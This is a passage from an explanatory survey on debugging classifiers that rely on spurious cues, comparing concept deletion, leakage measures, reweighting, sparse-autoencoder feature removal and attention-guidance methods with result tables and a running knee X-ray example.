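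The limits on users' gains differed between tasks. In the task where televisions appeared with fireplaces in training, users raised accuracy from 42.0% to only 45.9%. Greedy deletion reached 48.3%, compared with 88.0% for fine-tuning, so better judgement about those ten concepts would have helped little. For couches with cats, users raised accuracy from 68.0% to 75.1%, while greedy deletion reached 88.2%. That list contained better concepts to remove, though some of them may have looked sensible to a person.

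These users did much better than most of the people who had to notice a cue in a map or a row of pictures, but their task was easier. They knew which class had a problem and that the list probably contained something to remove. They also didn't have to work out the cue. The keyboard task's other classes were beach, bus, airplane and bird, and ConceptNet supplied concepts for all five class names, so the list may not have included "cat". A user could delete a concept meant for birds because it has nothing to do with keyboards, without guessing that it was responding to a cat.

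### Why the cue can survive deletion

Deleting a weight can unbalance the classes. Suppose the weights for "table" are 0.6 for "dog", 0.3 for "wood" and 0.1 for "legs". Without "dog", they add up to 0.4 instead of 1.0, so the classifier tends to mistake tables for other classes even when the wood and legs are plain to see. Yuksekgonul and colleagues correct this by scaling up the remaining weights to restore the original total, in this case by multiplying them by 2.5.

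They tested this on ten further combinations of class and cue, this time deleting the known cue themselves. Deletion alone raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%, and deletion with rescaling raised it to 75.0%. Fine-tuning reached 85.9%. For keyboards photographed with dogs, deleting "dog" lowered accuracy from 62% to 58%, and adding rescaling raised it to 72%.

A remaining concept can also carry the cue through concept leakage, where a concept's score contains information about the label or a cue that the concept itself doesn't account for. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether a person is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". A user who read the list of concepts would find nothing about basketball.

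In a post-hoc model, leakage can arise because concept vectors overlap. If the vectors for "cat" and "paw" have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5, moving the activations one unit towards "cat" raises the score for "paw" by 0.5. Deleting "cat" therefore leaves half of that signal in the "paw" score. In a bottleneck model that learns its concepts and labels together, training may encourage leakage. The engineer's knee classifier might give patients without bone spurs a bone spur score of 0.1 if there is no hospital tag and 0.3 if there is one. With a threshold of 0.5, both scores correctly indicate "no spur", but the final layer can use the difference to detect the tag.

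*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) expresses this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. If $C_i$ is the true value of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ the model's score for it and $Y$ the label, leakage about the task means that

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

The paper also counts a residual as a route for leakage, because it can pass on anything in the image. In the experiment with known cues, the version with a residual gained about 6 points from deletion and rescaling, and the version without one gained about 9. Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to leftover information about the cue in the residual. In the user study, however, the two versions gained almost the same amount, so a residual doesn't always undo an edit.

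There is also direct evidence of leakage. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes experiments in which the model still produced values for a concept after researchers covered the part of the image that showed it. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the label than their true values do. The excess was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and roughly twice that for two newer designs, each trained once. A fourth design scored only 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so there was little reason for information to leak into them. A low leakage score therefore doesn't guarantee that deleting a concept will change the model's answers.

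Measures like this need the true concept values, which an engineer with a finished classifier may not have. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested their measure mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the conditions. Rounding each concept score to 0 or 1 before computing the label is a partial remedy, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as ad hoc. Rounding would erase the difference between 0.1 and 0.3 in the knee example, but not a difference between 0.4 and 0.6.

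Even without leakage, deleting the cue fails if the model has learned little else. A classifier that relies almost entirely on the hospital tag has no useful weights for joint space or bone spurs, and removing the tag doesn't create them.

### When the absence of a cue is the cue

A classifier can also treat a missing cue as evidence. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with photographs of skin lesions. In a widely used collection, colourful patches often appear next to benign lesions. The researchers exaggerated this bias by adding an artificial patch to every benign training image but to none of the malignant ones. A network trained on these images can learn that a patch means "benign", that no patch means "malignant", or both.

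Hesse and colleagues tried to correct the network during training rather than delete concepts afterwards. The usual correction penalises the network for any emphasis on the patch in the attribution map for the correct class. Since only benign images had patches, this penalty affected only the benign score, and the network could still lower its malignant score whenever it detected a patch. They therefore added a second penalty on the patch's contribution to the malignant score in the same benign images.

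| Training | Accuracy without patches | Accuracy with patches on malignant images only | Malignant images with patches classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51% | 2% | 0% |
| Penalty on the benign score | 77% | 41% | 17% |
| Penalty on both scores | 81% | 59% | 43% |

The usual correction seemed to work fairly well on images without patches, but when the researchers put patches on malignant lesions, the network classified most of them as benign. With both penalties, the network was as accurate on images without patches as one trained on unbiased images. But it still misclassified more than half of the malignant lesions with patches, so the patches were still affecting its predictions.

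An attribution map for a malignant lesion can't show this kind of reliance, because the image contains no patch to highlight. The list in Yuksekgonul's study was similarly incomplete, because it showed only positive weights for one class. If the keyboard model also had a negative weight for cats under "airplane", a cat in the picture would still favour "keyboard" after the user had deleted the positive weight. In a concept bottleneck model, deleting a concept for all classes at once avoids this, but it also removes the concept from classes where it is relevant. Flowers, for example, are spurious for butterflies but relevant to daisies.

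### Turning the user's marks into weights

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) uses the deleted concepts to retrain the model. Its method, CBDebug, relies on the scores that a bottleneck model has already given every training image for every concept. If a user marks "beach" and "forest" as spurious, the scores for those concepts indicate roughly which images have which background, so nobody has to label the backgrounds by hand.

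CBDebug then gives each image a weight that weakens the link between the marked concepts and the label, with a technique called permutation weighting. It makes a copy of the data in which the labels are randomly shuffled, so that the concepts no longer predict them. A second classifier learns to tell rows of the shuffled data from rows of the original. If $\eta$ is its estimated probability that an image's combination of label and concept scores came from the shuffled data, the image receives the weight

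$$u = \frac{\eta}{1 - \eta}$$

If 100 photographs are split evenly between waterbirds and landbirds, and 90 show the bird on its matching background, shuffling the labels would leave about 25 photographs in each combination of bird label and background.

| Group | Original | Shuffled | $\eta$ | Weight $u$ | Images × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 45 | 25 | 25/70 = 0.36 | 0.56 | 25 |
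| Waterbirds on land | 5 | 25 | 25/30 = 0.83 | 5 | 25 |
| Landbirds on water | 5 | 25 | 25/30 = 0.83 | 5 | 25 |
| Landbirds on land | 45 | 25 | 25/70 = 0.36 | 0.56 | 25 |

After weighting, all four groups count equally, and the background no longer says anything about the bird.

CBDebug's actual weights are less accurate because concept scores only roughly indicate the background. For one randomly chosen user, the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set received an average weight of 7.1, whereas exact background labels would have given about 14.7. The 1,057 waterbirds on water received an average of 0.6 instead of about 0.27. With these weights, about 61% of the waterbirds and 12% of the landbirds are on water, compared with 95% and 5% originally. The background therefore still predicts the label, but much less strongly.

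Very large weights can make training unstable, so CBDebug also alters some of the images. It mostly picks those with low weights, which tend to fit the bias, and adds a marked concept without changing the label. For example, it might blend a photograph of a waterbird on water with a picture of bamboo. Finally, it retrains the model on the altered and weighted images.

This works less well for a cue without exceptions. If the 100 photographs were 50 waterbirds on water and 50 landbirds on land, every image would have $\eta = 1/3$ and a weight of 0.5, so the weighting would have no effect. Only the altered images could then break the link between bird type and background, and a faint overlay of bamboo is a poor substitute for a real photograph of a waterbird in a forest.

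### What six users and a language model achieved

Enouen and Galhotra tested CBDebug with six computer science graduate students. Each student marked spurious concepts for two kinds of model on two tasks, Waterbirds and a cats-and-dogs task with indoor or outdoor backgrounds. One model was a post-hoc bottleneck with text concepts. The other, PIP-Net, learns its concepts as image patches, so the students looked at examples instead of reading names. In the instructions, the researchers warned about shortcuts, with wolves and snow as the example, and said they had added some potentially spurious concepts to the text model's vocabulary. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

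| Correction | PIP-Net, birds | PIP-Net, cats and dogs | Post-hoc model, birds | Post-hoc model, cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Deletion | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Deletion alone slightly helped PIP-Net but damaged the post-hoc model. Enouen and Galhotra suspect this is because the post-hoc model used only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for PIP-Net, and so had fewer left to rely on.

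Ordinary retraining on the same biased images can bring the cue back through a different concept. "Forest" and "tree" were among the post-hoc model's top five concepts for landbirds. After the concepts users marked were deleted and the model was retrained the ordinary way, "bamboo" appeared in the top five. It was already in the vocabulary, but users had judged only the concepts the model was using at the time. After CBDebug, all five top concepts described birds.

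The largest gain was 26.1 points, for the post-hoc model on birds. Its final worst-group accuracy of 51.9% is still close to the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, and it varied between sessions with a standard deviation of 16.2 points. The gains for PIP-Net were smaller, and part of them may not require a user. Learning from Failure, which reweights images without human feedback, reached 75.4% on birds and 56.0% on cats and dogs. Its gain was nearly half of CBDebug's on birds and almost three quarters of it on cats and dogs.

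The students' average agreement about PIP-Net's patches was 97.9% on birds and 82.4% on cats and dogs. For the text concepts, it was only 51.4% and 44.8%. CBDebug still raised worst-group accuracy on both tasks, so it can apparently work despite a fair amount of disagreement. Retraining with randomly marked concepts would have helped show how much the exact choice matters.

The researchers also replaced the students with GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model already old in 2025, and asked it to judge each text concept. On birds, worst-group accuracy after CBDebug was 58.3% with the model's feedback and 51.9% with the students'. On cats and dogs, it was 87.5% with the model's and 89.3% with the students'. Given how much the results varied, neither judge was clearly better. On the CelebA hair task, the model's feedback raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from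 76.2% to 68.7%. On skin lesions, AUC rose from 0.393, which is worse than guessing, to 0.580.

A language model can judge such a list because the task needs only general knowledge of the category. It was prompted to mark concepts that were not physical attributes of the object and that might reflect a bias in the data. This criterion resembles the rule crowd workers applied to ImageNet and has the same difficulty with useful context, such as the mountain behind an ibex.

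### Disabling features in text classifiers

Text classifiers don't usually have named concepts either, but a person can often tell what a hidden feature responds to from the words that activate it. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) shows these words as a word cloud, with larger type for phrases that activate the feature more strongly. A cloud full of phrases like "love love" and "loves his" makes sense for a classifier that separates positive from negative reviews, but would be suspicious for one that sorts products into categories.

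Their classifiers had 30 such features each. If $\mathbf{f}$ contains the feature values and $\mathbf{W}$ the weights that connect them to the classes, the edited classifier computes

$$\mathbf{p} = \text{softmax}\big((\mathbf{W} \odot \mathbf{Q})\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}\big)$$

$\mathbf{Q}$ starts as a table of ones with the same shape as $\mathbf{W}$, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant for each class. To disable a feature, the researchers set its column in $\mathbf{Q}$ to zero, which removes it from every class. They then retrain the remaining weights on the original data without changing the features.

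Ten crowd workers judged each word cloud. In the first experiment, on restaurant and product reviews, they chose the class that the cloud seemed relevant to, and a feature scored well if the classifier used it for that class. The researchers trained on only 500 or 100 reviews so that some features would be useful and others would fit accidents of the sample. They ranked the features by score and disabled them in groups of ten to check whether people's ratings matched the effect on accuracy. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues report that human feedback improved the classifiers in further experiments, both with biased training data and with test data from a different source than the training data.

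A single hidden unit can respond to several unrelated things, so deleting it may remove something useful, while keeping it may preserve a spurious cue. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) address this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a language model's activations as a sum of many features, few of which are active at once. These features tend to be easier to interpret than individual units.

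Their method, SHIFT, first finds the features that affect the classifier most. For a feature $a$ and an input $x$, it estimates how much the classifier's output $m$ would change if the feature were zero:

$$IE(m; a; x) = m\big(x \mid do(a = 0)\big) - m(x)$$

If removing a feature lowers the score for "nurse" from 2.0 to 1.2, its effect is −0.8. A person then looks at the texts that activate each influential feature and removes the features they judge irrelevant to the task.

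The researchers tested this on short biographies of professors and nurses. In the training data, gender predicted the profession perfectly, so neither a user nor an algorithm could learn from exceptions that gender was the wrong reason. They measured accuracy on balanced data, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, and 50% means no connection.

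| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Choosing features by a person's judgement worked as well on average as choosing them automatically with access to balanced data, and it worked better on the worst group. When the automatic method chose among ordinary units instead of autoencoder features, worst-group accuracy was only 41.5%. So the person's knowledge of the profession was useful largely because the autoencoder had separated gender from everything else.

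Retraining on the same biased biographies also helped here, whereas retraining the bird model made it rely on backgrounds again. A likely reason is that SHIFT had removed most of the information about gender before retraining, while the bird model could still use "bamboo". But the evidence comes from one task with a cue that almost anyone would recognise, and it doesn't measure how much people's judgements would vary.

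Later work has automated the person's part. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) takes the 50 features most closely tied to the known cue and has a language model filter them. The autoencoders' scores before and after this filter had a correlation of 0.81, so filtering didn't greatly change which autoencoders did well. But the method had already used the known cue to find the features, so the language model did not have to discover anything. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tests a newer method on the same kind of biographies. It reports that the method needs much less computing time than SHIFT, particularly for large models, and fewer features, which would leave less for a person to read.

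If every arthritic X-ray in the engineer's training set has a hospital tag, SHIFT comes closest to what she needs, because it doesn't require any X-rays that break this pattern. She would still need an autoencoder for her image classifier that represents the tag as a separate feature. In Marks and colleagues' language model, the autoencoders left 1–15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and a cue in that remainder has no feature for a person to inspect. Autoencoders are especially likely to miss rare concepts. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) trains specialised autoencoders to capture them, and on the biographies these recovered features that a general autoencoder had left in the remainder.

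## Correcting a model from the relevant concepts alone

In every correction described so far, somebody had to pick out a feature the classifier shouldn't use, even if software had found the feature first. In a more ambitious approach, the user names only what belongs to the category, and training discourages the classifier from using anything else. In the earlier notation, the user supplies $R$ and the method shrinks $M$ to fit inside it, without anyone listing $M \setminus R$. The engineer could then correct her knee classifier without learning about the hospital tag.

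In *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) defend this approach by arguing that users can usually say what the categories mean but may not know the data's biases.

### Steering attention with the name of the category

Early versions needed people to outline objects in the images. In *Tell Me Where to Look* (2018), a classifier had learned to recognise boats from the water around them. Training it with 78 outlined boats brought its accuracy to 84% on the paper's own boat images.

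The method of Petryk and colleagues, GALS, replaces the outlines with a phrase. For Waterbirds they used "a photo of a bird" and "an image of a bird", which don't even distinguish the two classes. CLIP scores how well a photograph matches the phrase, and an attribution method marks the regions that raised the score. This gives a map $A_i$ for each image $x_i$, ideally close to 1 on the bird and close to 0 elsewhere. The classifier then learns the labels while paying a penalty for sensitivity to anything outside the bird:

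$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i \log \hat{y}_i \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\frac{dy}{dx_i}\,(1 - A_i)\right|$$

The first term is the usual classification error over $m$ images. In the second, $dy/dx_i$ is the pixel-by-pixel gradient described earlier, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A gradient of 0.4 adds 0.04 at a pixel where $A_i$ is 0.9, but 0.36 where $A_i$ is 0.1.

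The researchers tested GALS on the standard Waterbirds data, where 95% of the training backgrounds match the bird, and on a version where all of them do. The averages in the table weight the four groups equally.

| Training | Average, 95% match | Worst group, 95% match | Average, all match | Worst group, all match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.9% | 73.1% | 69.8% | 34.3% |
| Equal weight for each class | 86.7% | 73.7% | 70.5% | 34.8% |
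| GALS | 89.1% | 76.5% | 79.7% | 56.7% |

The gain in worst-group accuracy is only about 3 points in the first dataset but 22 in the second. When every background matches the class, the phrase supplies information that the labels lack. In a further experiment that supports this, Petryk and colleagues kept the same training images but tested the classifier on recognising the background, using phrases such as "a photo of a landscape". Worst-group accuracy on this task was 72.9% with standard training and 7.3 points higher with the phrases.

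GALS also helped with cues that nobody had planted or listed. In one task, the model had to predict whether people had described someone in an everyday photograph as a man or a woman, and the surrounding scenes and objects partly predicted the answer. Given the phrase "a photo of a person", GALS raised recognition of women from 66.8% to 74.2% but lowered recognition of men from 83.6% to 79.8%.

The Waterbirds results still don't show that relevant concepts alone are enough to correct a model. A worst-group accuracy of 56.7% is only slightly better than guessing between two classes. The researchers also chose settings such as $\lambda$ by accuracy on validation images in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. They didn't use background labels, but settings that reduced reliance on the background would tend to score better on those images. The engineer probably doesn't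 have a similarly balanced set of X-rays.

### From the whole object to its parts

Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, argue that a mask of the whole object is too coarse because it treats every part as equally useful, and that a robust classifier should look at features such as a bird's wings and long beak. They start with a network already trained on ImageNet. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, proposes concepts for each class, and GroundedSAM outlines the part of an image that matches a phrase. The researchers look for each concept in 30 images of its class and drop concepts that appear too rarely. This leaves 1,852 concepts for 500 classes, or fewer than four per class on average.

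For each training image, the outlines of all its concepts form a single mask $S$. A relevance map $\Phi$ traces the network's answer back to regions of the image and gives each position $p$ a value between 0 and 1. Retraining pulls the map towards the mask with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{concept} = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S}\log \Phi_p, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{non} = -\frac{1}{|\bar{S}|}\sum_{p \in \bar{S}}\log(1 - \Phi_p)$$

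The first term is large when a concept has little relevance, and the second is large when anything outside the mask, in $\bar{S}$, has a lot. A background position with a relevance of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the second sum, compared with 0.1 for a position with a relevance of 0.1. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.8\,(0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{concept} + 1.2\,\mathcal{L}_{non}) + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{cls}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{cls}$ rewards the network for staying confident in the class it already predicts. Without this last term, the maps would come to resemble the masks while accuracy fell sharply. Retraining takes only 1,500 images, three for each of the 500 classes.

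Elisha and colleagues tested the result on five benchmarks whose images differ from ordinary ImageNet photographs. The table gives accuracy for one network, ViT-B, and compares concept masks with plain outlines of the object. Gains were similar on SI-Score's other tests, which use moved and resized objects.

| Test images | Before | Object outlines | Concept masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 81.5% | 80.3% | 82.6% |
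| ImageNet-A: natural photographs that standard models get wrong | 16.1% | 24.1% | 26.1% |
| ObjectNet: varied poses, backgrounds and viewpoints | 35.1% | 41.7% | 42.3% |
| ImageNet-R: art, cartoons and sculptures | 33.8% | 36.0% | 36.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch: sketches | 35.5% | 36.0% | 36.3% |
| SI-Score: rotated objects | 39.2% | 46.3% | 46.8% |

Object outlines alone gave most of the improvement on all five benchmarks, including about 80% of it on ImageNet-A and over 90% on ObjectNet. Masks that GroundedSAM drew from just the class name did about as well as the outlines. The clearest advantage of concept masks is on ordinary photographs, where the outlines slightly reduced accuracy. The concept masks' lead on ImageNet-A is less certain, because another comparison in the same paper gives them 24.1% for the same network, no better than the outlines.

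That other comparison removes one part of the loss at a time. On ImageNet-A, removing the reward for relevance inside the mask changed almost nothing, while removing the penalty for relevance outside it lost 5 of the 8 points gained, so the benefit there came mainly from the penalty. Classes that the researchers left out of retraining also improved on ImageNet-A, by 8.0 points on average over four networks, compared with 7.3 for the classes they included. The networks may therefore have learned to rely more on the object in general, more than they learned the particular concepts on each list.

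These benchmarks don't isolate a known cue, and a network can fail on an unusual photograph for many reasons. The smaller gains on sketches and cartoons, which often have plain backgrounds, do suggest that the method reduces reliance on backgrounds. The relevance maps also matched object outlines better after retraining, but that is close to what the method trains them to do. *CAMAL* (2026), which presents another way to train attention with object masks, cautions that a model's attention may not affect its decision.

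A language model's list of relevant concepts can also be broader than a field guide's. Elisha and colleagues count a branch as useful evidence for a lorikeet and water as useful evidence for a duck. With Waterbirds, counting water as relevant would put the planted cue inside the mask. Their first check only drops rare concepts, so it wouldn't remove water. A second check, which measures how well the concepts cover the object, rejected nothing that had passed the first.

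### A classifier built from a list of concepts

A concept bottleneck model uses the list more strictly, because it computes the label only from concept scores. If the list contains only parts of a bird, the classifier should be unable to use the water. *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort* (Kim, Wang and Qiu, 2024) builds such a model without a human-written list. GPT-3 generates the concepts. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, then records whether the object in each training image has each concept. A network learns to predict these yes-or-no answers, and a small classifier learns to turn its predictions into a label.

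For Waterbirds, GPT-3 produced 444 attributes. The prompts asked for important features of each class and for things commonly seen around it, which encouraged answers such as "a beach or ocean scene". The researchers therefore added a filter to remove attributes that resemble words highly correlated with the label. To find these words, LLaVA described each training image in a sentence, GPT-3 extracted keywords, and the software measured how strongly each keyword correlated with the label. These words included "tree" (0.58), "perched" (0.50) and "water" (0.46). After filtering, 428 attributes remained.

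Nobody has to supply the cues, but this method still depends on knowing them, because the software identifies the planted backgrounds before it trains the classifier. The filter also can't distinguish spurious cues from relevant concepts, since both correlate with the label. Besides the beach scene and "a palm tree", it removed "a perching posture" and "a green body color", which describe the bird. With the knee X-rays, it might remove a narrowed joint space for the same reason.

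However, most of the method's improvement doesn't seem to depend on the filter. Kim, Wang and Qiu also used Metashifts, a dataset in which the training cats lie on beds or sofas and the training dogs appear with benches or bikes. On dogs, the worst group, a standard network scored 62.1% and the method without the filter scored 75.2%. Filtering out three of the 27 concepts (a leash, a cat bed and a cat toy) raised accuracy to 78.0%. The filter was also incomplete. In a task with can openers and letter openers, it removed "a can" but kept "a counter" and "a kitchen", and the finished model detected a counter in every can opener picture it classified correctly.

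On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 72.6% for standard training and 91.4% for a method that used group labels for the training images. For every method, the researchers decided when to stop training by checking worst-group accuracy on the validation images. This makes the comparison fair, but the engineer couldn't run the same check for an unknown tag.

### Accepting or rejecting altered images

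A person can also correct a classifier without listing any concepts or cues. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to alter each picture until a trained classifier changes its answer. A teacher then compares the original with the altered version and decides whether the feature that defines the class has changed.

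Suppose the classifier detects blond hair but relies partly on gender. To change its answer for a blond woman, the generator might turn her into a blond man. The teacher sees that the hair is still blond and doesn't have to notice that the person's gender changed. The altered picture is then added to the training data with the label "blond". After many such pictures, the classifier is retrained on data that contain far more blond men, and the cycle repeats.

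To decide when to stop, Bender and colleagues replace ordinary validation accuracy with feedback accuracy, which is the share of altered validation images that the teacher accepts as real changes of class:

$$ACC_{feedback} = \frac{N_{correct}}{N_{total}}$$

If the generator altered 200 images of arthritic knees until the classifier called them healthy, and the joint still looked arthritic in 170 of them, feedback accuracy would be 30/200, or 15%. The engineer could infer from this that the classifier relies on something other than signs of arthritis, even if she never worked out what.

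The researchers compared four teachers on a simple task. The classifier had to judge the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background was the spurious cue.

| Teacher | How it decides | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Looks at both images | Knowledge of the category |
| Oracle | Applies a second classifier | Training data without the planted correlation |
| Mask-based | Checks whether the changes fall mostly on the relevant region | The true location of that region |
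| Random | Accepts or rejects by chance | Nothing |

The oracle did best, but the human and mask-based teachers also improved the classifier after one round. The random teacher reduced it to guessing, so the altered images helped only when the teacher's answers were informative. The human result is the most direct evidence in this section that a person can correct a classifier with knowledge of the category alone. But almost anyone can judge the brightness of a square, and the experiment doesn't show how reliably radiologists would judge altered X-rays. Bender and colleagues say that human feedback becomes impractical for thousands of images.

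Most of their other experiments use the oracle. The table shows average accuracy over the four combinations of class and cue. For the first four tasks, the researchers used 1,000 images and a correlation setting of 0.96, where 1 means the cue always matches the label.

| Task | Cue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling or serious face | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 79.6% |
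| Blond or other hair | Gender | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Cancer cells in tissue | Hospital that supplied the slide | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| Stage of ovarian follicles in rats | Size of the follicle | 65.9% | 83.9% |

The copyright tag case closely resembles the engineer's problem. The method still worked on the squares and the faces when the cue always matched the label, because the generator can create the missing combinations. An engineer whose arthritic X-rays all carry the tag could in principle use it to generate untagged ones. But the oracle had learned from data where the tag no longer revealed the label, so these figures come from a teacher with knowledge that the engineer doesn't have.

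### Cues on the object or throughout the image

A mask of the knee joint would exclude a hospital tag in the corner of the X-ray. A chest drain is harder to exclude, because it can lie across the lung that the classifier is supposed to use. Petryk and colleagues acknowledge that GALS works only when the spurious cue and the relevant features are in different pixels. It wouldn't help a classifier that estimates age from faces but relies on race.

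A mask can fail badly when the spurious cue lies on the object itself. *Learning to Look* (Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi, 2025) used handwritten digits that each had their own colour in training, with the colours reversed in the test. A standard network got 0.1% right. So did a network trained with the gradient penalty that GALS adapts, using expert annotations instead of a phrase.

Yang and colleagues reached 64.9% with maps that a vision-language model drew from the word "digit". But they first reduced each map to a thin band along the digit's edges, to favour shape over colour. Somebody who knew only what digits look like could justify this step, since shape defines a digit. In their other test, grey patches near the border revealed the label. Here they relied on knowing the cue, because they added phrases such as "corner patch" so that the software would treat the patches as background. Accuracy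 rose from 52.8% to 96.2%.

The altered images were more effective against a cue that was part of the object itself. A growing follicle has more layers of cells around the egg than a primordial one, and is usually larger. In the dataset that Bender and colleagues assembled, size alone gives the right label for 1,235 of 1,507 images, or 82%. Outlining the follicle can't hide its size, but a generator can enlarge a primordial follicle without adding cells, and the teacher can answer that its stage hasn't changed. Average group accuracy rose by 18 points, to 83.9%, compared with 79.8% for the best rival method. A human teacher would need specialist knowledge, and one who usually judged by size might mistake the enlarged follicle for a growing one.

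Some cues have no particular location. For example, hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, which can change the appearance of a whole image. In this case, altered images raised accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, although a rival method with perfect labels for the cue reached 81.3%. This is the closest evidence for a cue such as blur, which none of these studies tested. A penalty outside the object might discourage reliance on the blurred backgrounds that Adebayo and colleagues planted, but it couldn't stop the model from using blur that also covered the object. In a bottleneck, blur could affect the score of every concept on the list.

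### Concepts missing from the list

An incomplete list of relevant concepts can harm a classifier that relies on relevant evidence. If a radiologist forgets to list calcification, the method of Elisha and colleagues will penalise the network for using it, just as it would for using the hospital tag. A bottleneck model would have no score for calcification.

Elisha and colleagues varied the length of their list by changing how common a concept had to be and how well it had to cover the object. The table gives accuracy for ViT-B.

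| Concepts kept | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| 694 (strict thresholds) | 24.6% | 44.2% |
| 1,852 (thresholds used in the main tests) | 27.9% | 48.5% |
| 2,435 (loose thresholds) | 25.1% | 44.9% |

Removing more than half of the concepts lowered accuracy by about 3 to 4 points, as did adding several hundred weaker ones. But the language model's original, unchecked list gave 26.0% and 47.2%, better than the loose thresholds, so accuracy doesn't simply rise with the quality of the list. The strict thresholds removed concepts that were rare or had poor coverage, which may not be the ones people forget.

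On Waterbirds, Kim, Wang and Qiu compared attribute lists of different lengths, with LLaVA supplying the answers. Average accuracy was 83.8% with 112 attributes, 94.1% with 370 and 94.2% with 428, while worst-group accuracy stayed between 80.5% and 83.2%. The same 112 attributes gave an average accuracy of 98.4% when people supplied the labels, so the shortest list wasn't necessarily incomplete. Extra attributes may have compensated for LLaVA's mistakes.

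People can reject altered images without a list, so a radiologist could take calcification into account when she saw it even if she had forgotten to mention it. The studies above don't test how well a person with an incomplete idea of the category would do. For specialised fields such as medicine, Elisha and colleagues recommend lists from experts or from language models trained for the field, so the gaps and disagreements in people's first lists would matter again.

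### When the software shares the bias

Even with a perfect list of relevant concepts, software must still find each one in the image. GALS, for example, fails when CLIP highlights the wrong region. Petryk and colleagues show pictures in which CLIP's map missed the bird or the meat, and the classifier then relied on the distractions.

The clearest evidence comes from the list of 112 bird attributes, none of which describes the background. Kim, Wang and Qiu compared three bottleneck models that use this list but get their concept scores differently.

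| Source of the concept scores | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to each phrase in CLIP | 31.6% | 91.7% |
| Network trained on LLaVA's answers | 80.8% | 83.8% |
| Network trained on human labels | 85.0% | 98.4% |

The classifier did worse than guessing on its worst group when it used CLIP's scores, although every concept on the list was relevant. The researchers also trained a second classifier to predict the background from the bird scores. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and this classifier was right 72.8% of the time with CLIP's scores and 53.0% with those learned from human labels. CLIP may have learned to associate certain birds with the sea, or its finely graded scores may allow more concept leakage than yes-or-no answers. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

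LLaVA was also inaccurate, and on average only 21% of its "yes" answers matched the human labels. It was strongly biased too. When asked directly whether a picture showed a waterbird or a landbird, it correctly identified only 4% of landbirds on water, although the overall worst-group figure in the same passage contradicts this. A classifier built from its answers about separate attributes still did far better, so breaking a category into attributes can apparently help even when the model is biased about the category itself.

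The background could still affect LLaVA's answers about single attributes. It often said that an opener lying on a wooden table was itself made of wood. Kim, Wang and Qiu fixed this by cutting out the object before asking about wood and one other attribute, which raised worst-group accuracy from 80% to 90%. They first had to look through LLaVA's mistakes and notice the tables to know that they should remove the background.

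The image generator can also miss a cue, and a teacher can only reject changes that the generator makes. Bender and colleagues tried three older generators in place of their own. One corrected the reliance on the copyright tag just as well (79.4%) but did not help with the squares, and none of the three raised accuracy on the tissue slides. An engineer using such a generator might believe she had checked her classifier thoroughly when she had never seen the cue change.

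She could adapt the background test to her own concept scores. Even if she had never noticed the tags, she could use hospital records to find out where each X-ray came from. She could then check whether the scores for joint space and bone spurs predict the hospital. She would have to do this separately for each grade of arthritis, because a specialist clinic has more severe cases and even accurate scores would partly predict the hospital.
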